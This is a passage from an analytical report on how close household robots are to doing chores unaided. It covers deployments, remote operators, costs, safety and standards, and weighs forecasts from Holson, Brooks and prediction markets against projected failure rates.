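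Figure's best-known factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 humanoid loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. In November 2025 Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 parts loaded in an eleven-month deployment, or about 72 parts per running hour. Those hours equal about 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, so the robot was idle or absent for roughly half of the deployment. The targets were an 84-second cycle, correct placement of more than 99% of parts, and no interventions during a shift. The robot loaded the same few parts into the same fixture each time, and conventional robots did the welding.

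### Towels, napkins and offices

The American company Dyna Robotics has some of the best evidence of endurance. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins with no human interventions. Its success rate was 99.4%, which implies about five badly folded napkins. The robot reportedly worked at roughly 60% of a person's speed, but this figure is harder to interpret. The robot averaged 102 seconds per napkin, so the person in the comparison would have needed about a minute, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

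Dyna's robot also folded over 200,000 towels at a commercial laundry in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The laundry could accept about 2,000 rejected towels because someone can refold them. The robot also handles the same kind of clean towel thousands of times. Dyna has shown its robot folding shirts of different sizes and fabrics at about 40 an hour, but its commercial work covers only towels and napkins.

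Offices are somewhere between a laundry and a home. Loki Robotics has run eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and company premises for more than six months, so its robots can evidently last a working day. But the company acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A customer who sees a clean office wouldn't necessarily know how often the robots needed that help.

### Companies that use Physical Intelligence's models

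An announcement from Physical Intelligence (2026) includes accounts from two of its partners, Ultra and Weave. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. One of them, running the π0.6 model, worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, and a remote team stepped in when the model had trouble. If the percentage is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes.

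Ultra fits its robots into existing workstations, so warehouses don't need to rebuild their packing lines. To simplify the job, it divides each customer's workflow into small subtasks and prompts the model with them. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to work out the subtasks itself.

Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to π0.6's pre-training, missed grasps per load fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. This is good evidence that data from a job helps a robot do that job, but weaker evidence that the robot is reliable, since a robot that had needed 20 interventions per load would still need ten. Both partners also wrote their accounts for Physical Intelligence's website, which is unlikely to publish an account of a failed deployment.

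By October 2026, jobs at Physical Intelligence's partners included cooking, farm work and loading a dump truck with a wheel loader in Utah. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that other companies can now adapt its models by uploading recordings from their own robots and fine-tuning a model, which they usually run in the cloud. Almond, a robot maker, took four days to get its robot to remove the rough edges from small metal parts this way.

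The variety of jobs suggests that one model can be a useful starting point for many robots. But each company adapts the model to its own task, and a robot in an unfamiliar home wouldn't have four days to prepare. Some of the companies also had trouble with network connections. A packing robot can stop until the connection returns, but a robot that stops while pouring water into a tank may let it overflow.

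### NEO and its remote experts

In October 2025 the American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reported that US deliveries were expected to begin later in 2026. It is unclear whether they have begun. In November 2026 smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that 1X's California factory was producing robots, but still used the future tense for what the first owners would receive.

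NEO should be able to do basic chores alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example and suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. For other jobs, the owner can book an "Expert Mode" session, in which a 1X employee controls the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The employee can't connect without the owner's permission, and lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session. Owners can also use a headset to control the robot themselves. 1X will initially block NEO from cooking.

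When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO in 2025, it did none of the tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025). It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was controlling it, these results are evidence about NEO's body and remote controls, not its AI.

A year later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under the control of an operator in a headset. The orders therefore show that some people will put down 1X's refundable deposit of only $200, but not that the robot can do the housework by itself.

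### Tau's cleaning service

In July 2026, Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean San Francisco homes for $30 an hour. One trained operator controls each robot for the whole visit, with some help from AI, and watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robots can already vacuum and mop without human help. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* reports that they need an operator to load a dishwasher, make a bed, clean a toilet or scrub a bathtub.

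A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* carried out the most useful independent test, booking a cleaning without at first mentioning being a journalist, so Tau had no reason to prepare specially for the visit. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and the company didn't charge for the visit. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

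MarketWatch tested two of Tau's robots in October. They were good at vacuuming, dusting and mopping but had much more trouble loading a dishwasher, according to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*. If operators were controlling the robots during the dishwasher task, as Newsit's list suggests, better AI alone might not solve the problem, because the robots have simple claws for hands and their operators may not be able to feel what the claws touch.

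Other customers were fairly satisfied. One told *USA Today* that the robot was slower than a human cleaner but that she didn't have to redo anything. Another found that it wiped a surface well but was less effective on the bathtub. These customers aren't a random sample. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) describes them as selected applicants, and Tau uses invitation codes to control their number and location. People who apply for a robot cleaner are probably more patient with robots than most people are.

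By November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. It was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. One booking may only reflect curiosity, so the number of customers who keep paying every week would be much better evidence of demand. The share of visits that ended early would indicate reliability better than positive reviews.

### Weave's laundry robots and the SeeLight S1

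Weave also sells robots for homes. The first, Isaac 0, stands in one place and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. According to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, the robot can fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops alone, but needs a remote operator for items such as trousers, underwear and pillowcases. Operators also make five- to ten-second corrections. The owner leaves the clean laundry on a table next to the robot, so it doesn't have to find anything.

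In July 2026 Weave began taking orders for Isaac 1, which should also make beds and tidy rooms. It costs $7,999, or $449 a month (PYMNTS, *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). It has wheels instead of legs, and no fingers (Popa, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, 2026). That design is sensible for laundry if Holson is right about how much a simple gripper can do, but it would be more of a handicap in a kitchen, where a robot may have to open a stuck lid.

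The Chinese company GigaAI has demonstrated a task closer to the coffee test. In a model apartment in Wuhan, its wheeled robot, the SeeLight S1, fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The robots had trained in the apartment for up to a month, so neither the kitchen nor the microwave was new to them. Shen and Du (2026) describe the demonstration in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*.

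GigaAI says the robot plans and carries out its own actions rather than following a script. The article gives no success rate and doesn't separate autonomous work from any remote help. It is also unclear how many ordinary homes have taken part. In June the company said 100 robots had entered household testing, yet it also planned to open the trials to real households the following quarter.

People who tried the robot's housekeeping reported that it could take more than five minutes to tidy four books and more than ten to fold one piece of clothing, and that it sometimes spilled water when it tried to grasp a mug. Spilling is the most worrying of these problems for a coffee robot, because a household can tolerate slow tidying.

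None of these four companies appears to have published a figure comparable to Figure's 56% in 30 rented homes.

### How many robots one person can help

If a robot needs two minutes of an operator's time in every ten, one operator can help at most

10 ÷ 2 = 5 robots

and only if the robots never need help at the same time. In practice, their requests will overlap. In a standard queueing model with random requests, five robots sharing one operator would each spend about 20% of their time waiting, so together they would do only as much work as four robots that always got help immediately. With three robots per operator, waiting would take up about 8% of their time.

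Waiting for an operator mainly delays a laundry robot, but it can be hazardous when a robot is making coffee. If the robot starts the machine and then detects no cup under the spout, it needs help within a few seconds. A company would have to keep some operators free for such emergencies, so it could run fewer robots per operator.

Short corrections help only if the operator can understand the situation quickly. Suppose a robot needs ten corrections of ten seconds each while folding laundry for an hour. That is 100 seconds of work, so one operator could in principle help 36 robots. If the operator also needs 30 seconds each time to look around and work out what went wrong, the total rises to 400 seconds, and one operator could help at most nine.

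### What the robots cost

The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, plans to sell its IRON humanoid for about as much as one of its electric cars and may also charge regular fees for new software, according to Origo's *Egy autó áráért költözhet be otthonunkba a kínaiak félelmetesen élethű robotja* (2026). Tau's robots cost about $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026).

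| Robot | Type | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave Isaac 1 | Wheeled, no fingers | $7,999, or $449 a month | PYMNTS |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | $13,500 | Rivière and Denain |
| 1X NEO | Humanoid | $20,000, or $499 a month | SlashGear |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | Household robot | $40,000 | Rivière and Denain |
| Figure 03 | Humanoid | $130,000 | Rivière and Denain |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Box unloader | $300,000–500,000 (estimate) | Rivière and Denain |

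The purchase price is only part of what an hour of robot work costs. Ignoring repairs, transport, insurance and electricity,

cost per hour = (price ÷ working hours over the robot's life) + (operator's hourly cost × share of time the operator is needed)

For example, suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, and an operator costs $30 an hour.

| Share of time with an operator | Most robots per operator | Hourly cost, $50,000 robot | Hourly cost, $20,000 robot |
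|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $38.33 | $33.33 |
| 50% | 2 | $23.33 | $18.33 |
| 20% | 5 | $14.33 | $9.33 |
| 5% | 20 | $9.83 | $4.83 |
| 1% | 100 | $8.63 | $3.63 |

On these assumptions, Tau's original price of $30 an hour wouldn't have covered the cost of the robot and its operator. The company may accept a loss for now because it uses recordings of the visits to train its models.

Most of the savings come from the first reductions in the operator's share. Reducing it from 100% to 20% saves $24 an hour, but reducing it from 5% to 1% saves only $1.20. A company could therefore profit from robots that regularly need help, and customers might have strangers looking into their homes for years.

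A robot with a low hourly cost can still be more expensive per job than a person, because robots are slow. Human cleaners in San Francisco charge about $85 an hour on average, according to figures Newsit quotes. At $30 an hour, a robot is cheaper only if it takes less than about 2.8 times as long (85 ÷ 30) to do the same job. Rivière and Denain found that household robots are typically two to ten times slower than people.

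A robot that the household owns can work while everyone is out, so its speed matters less. Rivière and Denain think that a robot with better than 90% reliability at folding laundry and cleaning would find a large market even at about $20,000. That seems reasonable for laundry, but a robot that made four cups of coffee a day at 90% reliability would fail about once every two and a half days, and each failure could spill hot coffee on the floor.

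### Hot coffee, falls and children

Even the 99.9% reliability of a very good warehouse robot might not be enough for carrying hot drinks. Four cups a day is 1,460 a year, so a 0.1% chance of spilling each one means about 1.5 spills a year. Most would only make a mess, but one could scald a child. Success rates don't measure how much harm a failure does.

Tau avoids some of these risks by limiting its service. Its robots don't use ladders, handle medication or cash, or clean up biohazards, and an adult has to stay at home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. These precautions are sensible, but requiring an adult makes the service less convenient and its safety record less informative, because an accident-free visit with an adult there isn't strong evidence that the robot would be safe alone with a toddler or a dog.

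The robot itself can also hurt someone by falling. NEO is 1.68 m tall and weighs 30 kg. If it toppled like a stiff, uniform rod of length *L*, the top of its head would reach the floor at

√(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.68) ≈ 7 m/s

or about 25 km/h. A real robot could bend its knees to fall more gently, and NEO's soft body would absorb some of the impact. Wheels reduce the risk considerably, but a wheeled robot may be unable to climb stairs.

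The risk of falling also complicates the emergency stop. An industrial arm can cut its motors and hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged robot that loses power usually collapses. If it is leaning over a child, cutting the power could be more dangerous than letting it continue.

### Standards and liability

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the existing safety standard closest to these robots. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and ISO, the international standards body, was revising it in 2025. ISO 10218, which received a major update that year, covers industrial robots in factories, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a kitchen. Neither standard fully covers robots that have to keep moving to stay upright.

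In 2025 ISO was also drafting a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. It covers only industrial robots, so even a finished version wouldn't set requirements for humanoids in homes. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, includes requirements for machines whose behaviour changes through learning, which matters for a robot that receives new software every few weeks.

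Responsibility for an accident may be hard to assign. If NEO breaks a glass jug during an Expert Mode session, the cause might be the operator, the network connection, wear in the robot's hand or the owner who left the jug at the edge of the counter. New European product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules should help people injured by faulty software, but they may still need the company's recordings to find out who or what was in control.

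### Cameras and repairs

A robot that makes coffee in an unfamiliar home has to look around the kitchen and inside the cupboards. When a remote operator helps, a stranger sees all of this too. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, but smartmania.cz points out that blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table. 1X also lets owners declare rooms off-limits, though the robot then can't clean those rooms.

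Tau keeps its recordings without blurring faces and uses them to train its models. Customers can't refuse recording. They can ask Tau to delete the footage afterwards, but Tau can't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Tau has disabled its robots' microphones, whereas 1X's operators can hear as well as see, according to BGR. Hackers are also a concern for both companies' customers. More autonomous robots would need fewer live operators, but they would still have cameras, and companies would still want the recordings.

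Robots wear out more slowly in homes than in warehouses, which is one reason Hindustan Times expects them to start with mainly low-intensity work, perhaps in homes. But a warehouse can keep technicians and spare parts nearby, while a household whose robot breaks has to wait for a repair or send back a 30 kg machine. NEO comes with a three-year warranty if the customer pays the full price. Its hands are waterproof, but the rest of its body isn't, so spilled coffee could damage it.

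## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Only a few forecasts about home robots can be checked so far. They suggest that first demonstrations tend to come earlier than sceptics expect, and dependable products later than optimists expect. Almost all of the forecasters make robots, invest in them or compete with someone who does.

A forecast of "home robots by 2030" can mean that a robot succeeds once, that a company sells one, or that millions of households use one. 1X has taken orders for its home robot NEO since October 2025, although a remote operator has to do much of the robot's work. A forecast about a product can therefore come true while the robot still lacks the ability people had in mind.

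### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works at the warehouse-robot company Robust AI, thought home robots were at least 15 years away. A robot sports event had disappointed him because people mainly want robots to do their chores, so in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* he offered medals for fifteen household tasks, which he demonstrated himself. To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of its robot doing a task autonomously in no more than ten times as long as Holson took.

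He chose tasks that seemed to need abilities robots lacked: sensing force at the wrist, controlling individual fingers, feeling what they touch, and working precisely. He expected a robot to get through the easiest door by December, and thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. He later told Scientific American that he had expected even the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half, so he may remember his forecast as more optimistic than it was.

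IHMC Robotics won the first door medal in October. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) described robots doing most of the other tasks.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
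| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday | Use a dog-poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

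Press reports credit Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total apparently includes peeling an orange, which the company itself didn't count because its robot used a tool. The robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop a bunch of keys into its hand. The company didn't try the dress shirt because its gripper is too wide for the sleeve. The silver-medal door task was still unclaimed even though a robot had passed the harder gold-medal one, so an unclaimed medal doesn't necessarily mean robots can't do the task.

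The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A standard vision-language model fine-tuned without the company's robot pre-training never succeeded and got 9% of the way through.

Robots completed nearly all the challenges within three months, about fifteen months sooner than Holson had expected. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* describes the fifteen harder tasks he set in response, which include separating an egg, hammering in a nail, fitting a duvet cover, sorting a hand of cards, and taking the trash out to the curb. Some readers had complained that the robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up ketchup without leaving residue. In August 2026, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* reported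 on other contests, in which humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

### What a medal shows

Holson meant the tasks to test abilities that robots lacked, but robots with simple grippers and no force sensors did most of them. The medals therefore show that these tasks needed less touch and finger control than he thought, not that robots have acquired those abilities. He still doesn't know how a robot without touch would find a key in a pocket.

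A medal also requires only one success. A robot with a 52% success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.48³). Holson says that such a robot might still fail with different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data.

The results are nevertheless better evidence than a company's usual demonstration, because an outsider chose the tasks, they varied widely, and Physical Intelligence says it treated them as a side project. A single success might have come from a lucky choice of task, but ten or so suggest that a company can teach its robots a new short chore with little effort. Doing chores in a stranger's house is a different ability. The coffee test measures that ability better because the unfamiliar house is part of the task, although one success there would still be weak evidence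 of reliability.

Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, which means 2032 or later. He changed his mind because he had expected to wait much longer for even a plausible demonstration of useful work in a human space. He hasn't changed his mind about how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. His example is Waymo, whose cars were driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. (Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the wait was shorter there.)

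### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a founder of Robust AI, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. The table lists the predictions closest to household work, with his assessments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

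| Prediction from 2018 | Lab demonstration | Product or general use | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Not before 2026 | Not before 2030 if expensive, 2035 if affordable | No lab demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands | No date | Not before 2030, but by 2040 ("I hope!") | Very slow progress |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No date | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
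| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. If nobody ever builds a delivery robot that climbs the front steps, Brooks will still have been right. His record is good evidence that he wasn't too pessimistic in 2018, but it doesn't help much in predicting when these robots will arrive.

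His newer prediction is harder to check. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and he doesn't say what would prove him wrong.

The prediction about moving around homes is much more useful. In mid-2026 Brooks complained that the "homes" in films of humanoid robots were movie sets with wide walkways and nobody around. About two months later, Figure tested its robots in 30 real homes on tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. These tasks don't require climbing steps, so the trial probably doesn't meet his full description, but it makes 2026 look like a good guess for a first demonstration.

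Brooks has more practical experience than most forecasters. He co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies to factories. But he also competes with humanoid makers. Holson works at a company Brooks founded, so two of the best-known sceptics aren't fully independent of each other.

### Dates from companies and investors

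According to *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026), Elon Musk said early in 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would probably come out by the end of 2027. Musk then announced that Tesla would stop making two of its car models and use their factory in Fremont, California, to build robots. The decision suggests he takes the plan seriously, but it also gives him a reason to want investors to believe the date.

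1X planned to make its first US deliveries of NEO in 2026, but by November it was still unclear whether they had begun. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* quotes the company's warning to customers at launch that "there will be mistakes", but still forecasts useful home robots within a couple of years.

Brett Adcock of Figure argued at GTC, Nvidia's conference, that the main challenge was general-purpose intelligence, not manufacturing. His claim has no date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Figure also has a large financial stake in people's expectations. Activant Capital, an investment firm, put the company's valuation at $39 billion before it had any revenue.

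Brooks quotes an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company as saying that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. With about 130 million households, that would be 13 million robots. In October 2025 the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that companies worldwide would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031 (Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters). The executive's claim implies almost four times as many in the United States alone.

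In April 2024 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that people would have a domestic robot for about $1,000 a month within two or three years, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks claims made on the *All-In* podcast. He overestimated the price, since NEO costs $499 a month and Weave's Isaac 1 $449. But by the site's criteria, the robot must be able to do several chores, such as washing dishes and laundry, and nobody has shown that either robot can do that without help. His co-host David Sacks expected such robots to take more than five years to become widely available, a prediction that can be checked in April 2029.

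Some people in the industry are more cautious. The robot maker Sanctuary AI expects humanoids in homes in three to seven years (Koetsier, *Sanctuary AI*). The interview mentions Canada's first AI minister, who took office in May 2025, so the range starts in 2028 at the earliest. The startup founder Minas Liarokapis said in September 2025 that humanoids would take more than ten years to enter homes (Value The Markets, *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*). Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, wasn't sure his company believed in home humanoids "in the foreseeable future" (Longreads, *Kicking Robots*, 2025).

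Caution from someone who sells robots is usually more credible than enthusiasm, because it could cost the company money. In August 2026 the chief executive of a company known for backflipping robots said robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment", even though the company's stock had just risen 460% (Fortune's *Home robots*). But caution can also serve a company's interests. Boston Dynamics, for example, sells mainly to industry, and Weave's chief executive, who compared today's humanoids to Apple's failed Newton handheld computer, sells a competing robot with wheels.

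### What the forecasting platforms predict

Manifold users bet play money and Metaculus users enter estimates, so forecasters on both sites have little financial reason to favour one answer or to spend long on a question.

The forecast closest to this subject is a Manifold market on whether any robot will pass the coffee test before 2029. To pass, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make a proper cup of coffee within 20 minutes. A public report must describe the robot and the test, and a journal or news outlet must cover it. One success is enough, so a robot that usually fails could pass.

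One Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new jobs from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Other questions on the two sites are about reliable household robots and competent robot cooks.

| Question | Earlier reading | Latest available reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test passed once before 2029 | Manifold: 56%, 18 traders, 2 November 2025 | Manifold: 73%, 22 traders, 9 May 2026 |
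| Coffee test passed once before 2030 | | Manifold: 80%, 14 traders, 9 April 2025 |
| Robot that learns from video on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 | Metaculus: 42%, 70 forecasters, 20 October 2025 | Metaculus: 74%, 112 forecasters, 21 July 2026 |
| Tesla robots available to US consumers | | Metaculus: May 2029 (range July 2027 to June 2033), 161 forecasters, 20 October 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Manifold: 67%, 560 traders, 17 January 2025 | Manifold: 49%, 640 traders, 16 December 2025 |
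| Date of a reliable, general household robot | | Metaculus: August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038), 53 forecasters, 24 October 2025 |
| Competent cook in any kitchen before 2030 | Metaculus: 27%, 296 forecasters, 20 October 2024 | Metaculus: 26%, 302 forecasters, 21 September 2025 |

The coffee markets are too small to trust to within 20 percentage points. In July 2025, the 23 traders in a separate market, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created*, put 38% on a first success in 2025–2027 and 33% on 2028–2030. Spreading the second figure evenly over its three years gives a 60% chance of success before 2030. Three months earlier, 14 traders had put that chance at 80%. One commenter on the 2029 market predicted success in 2026 based on a product launch video. Someone complained in a follow-up that the company was still collecting training data in its first customers' homes.

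The 74% forecast on Metaculus partly reflects uncertainty about the question's criteria, which the site lists among the factors that make a "yes" more likely. Another factor it lists is that many robots already cost less than $20,000.

Forecasters thought robots were much more likely to make a single cup of coffee than to cook competently or do housework reliably. Their estimate for reliable housework fell during 2025, while their estimate for the coffee test rose between November 2025 and May 2026. But the last housework estimate dates from six days before Physical Intelligence published its Olympic results, and traders may have become more optimistic about housework since then. The two trends therefore don't necessarily show that confidence in demonstrations grew while confidence in products shrank.

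### Which way the errors run

The table sets the clearest misses side by side. It leaves out Musk's date and the 10% claim, which aren't due yet.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Holson, 2025: robots need up to 18 months for his challenges | They did nearly all of them in three | Too slow |
| Holson, 2025: using a key and spreading peanut butter need force sensing | Cameras and more demonstrations were enough | Too slow |
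| A writer, about six years ago: sidewalk delivery robots will soon be everywhere | The company grew a lot, but its robots aren't everywhere | Too fast |
| Palihapitiya, 2024: a home robot for several chores by 2026–2027 | Cheaper robots are on offer, but need human help | Probably too fast |
| Rintamaki, 2026: human speed and 90% general reliability could come by the end of 2026 | Figure's robot succeeded in 56% of attempts at three chores | Almost certainly too fast |

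In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the writer recalls his own mistake about Starship's delivery robots. They worked well when he watched them deliver lunch at George Mason University, but they didn't spread as fast as he expected. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, and the cost of the people who maintain them. Rintamaki called the last forecast, from *The One Nine Thesis*, "very provocative" and gave it only as a possibility.

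Both of the "too slow" entries concern demonstrations, and the others concern products, wide use or general reliability. This fits the pattern, but five forecasts are too few to establish it. Sceptics have mostly forecast demonstrations and optimists have mostly forecast products, so we can't easily tell whether the errors come from the type of forecast or the type of forecaster. Holson is the most informative case because he has made both types of forecast. He was wrong about the demonstrations and then shortened his estimate for products by nine years, but we won't know whether that was enough until the 2030s.

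Brooks's predictions don't fit as well. He thought someone might demonstrate delivery to the inside of a front door as early as 2025, but by mid-2026 nobody had. So demonstrations have come earlier than forecast mainly for chores that a robot can do with simple grippers in a place it knows, and later than forecast for jobs that involve climbing steps or supporting a person's weight.

The delay between demonstration and product may also be shorter for home robots than it was for driverless cars. Kyle Vogt argues that a home robot needs to succeed only 90–99% of the time, because a failure leaves a toy on the floor, whereas a car's failure can kill someone (Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*). Vogt used to run Cruise, whose driverless taxis General Motors took off the road in 2023, and now runs The Bot Company, which hopes to sell a home robot for less than $10,000.

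## From the present gap to a date: the arguments

In September 2026, Figure's robot failed 44% of its attempts at three chores in unfamiliar homes. A household might want it to fail only 1%. Nobody has measured how quickly such failure rates are falling, so most forecasts rest on comparisons with other technologies or on arguments about research and factories.

### Four milestones

People who disagree about when "home robots" will arrive often mean different events.

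| Milestone | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First success | A robot makes coffee once in a home it has never entered | No public demonstration |
| Reliable chores | A robot completes 99% of its attempts at a few chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% on three chores |
| Independent housework | A robot does many chores without remote help | Operators still do much of the work |
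| Mass use | Millions of robots work in homes | A few trials and services |

Traders on Manifold gave a 73% chance of a first success before 2029, while Holson thinks home robots are at least six years away. Both could be right, because Holson means a product that people can rely on. The unnamed chief executive was predicting mass use, with humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036, but a robot with poor hands could still fold towels reliably.

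The milestones needn't arrive in this order. If millions of people bought robots that depended on remote operators, mass use would come before independent housework. Sales are also a poor guide to usefulness. Hindustan Times, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 were meant for research, shows or gathering data.

### A simple projection

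Suppose the failure rate halves at regular intervals. Getting from 44% to 1% then takes log₂(44 ÷ 1) ≈ 5.5 halvings.

| Target failure rate | Halvings needed | Halving every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 5.5 | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 18 years |

Counting from September 2026, the robot would reach 1% in mid-2029, early 2032 or the second half of 2037.

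Nobody knows the halving time. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% success compares models trained without and with the Index dataset in the same experiment, so it measures the effect of the dataset rather than of a year's work. The corresponding failure rates were 91% and 44%, slightly more than one halving.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02. This is closer to a comparison over time. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in a single place where it had trained. This is progress, but it doesn't give a halving time either, because the test became harder while the success rate stayed about the same.

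Repeating the trial would show how quickly failures are falling. If Figure tested its latest model on the same chores in 30 new homes in September 2027, the failure rate should be about 11% if failures halve every six months, 22% if they halve every 12 months, and 31% if they halve every 24 months. With 420 attempts, it would be easy to tell 11% from 31%, but perhaps not 22% from 31%.

The halving time could also change. Some early improvements may be easy, because Figure's scoring was strict. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), an attempt failed if the robot took more than a minute per toy, or if the corners of a folded towel were more than about an inch apart. A slightly faster or neater robot would pass some attempts that this one failed. Later improvements may be harder, because the remaining problems are rare. Many living rooms have a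 toy under the sofa, so a company will soon collect enough examples to deal with that, but a toy tied to a table leg might turn up in one home in a thousand.

More data can help with rare problems, but if halving the failure rate takes four times as much data, cutting it from 44% to 1% takes 44² ≈ 1,900 times as much. A hundredfold increase in data would reduce the failure rate only to 4.4%.

The best available measurement of how quickly a physical AI system improves comes from cars. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that the distance Tesla's self-driving software covers before the driver has to take over doubles about every 20 months. For software and reasoning tasks, METR used a different measure, the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, which doubles every two to six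 months.

Both rates can be applied to the robot if failures occur at random during an attempt. The chance of success is then e^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the average number of failures per attempt. Raising the success rate from 56% to 99% means reducing *λ* from 0.58 to 0.01, or halving it about 5.9 times. That takes nearly ten years at Tesla's rate, or just under two with a doubling time of four months, as in software.

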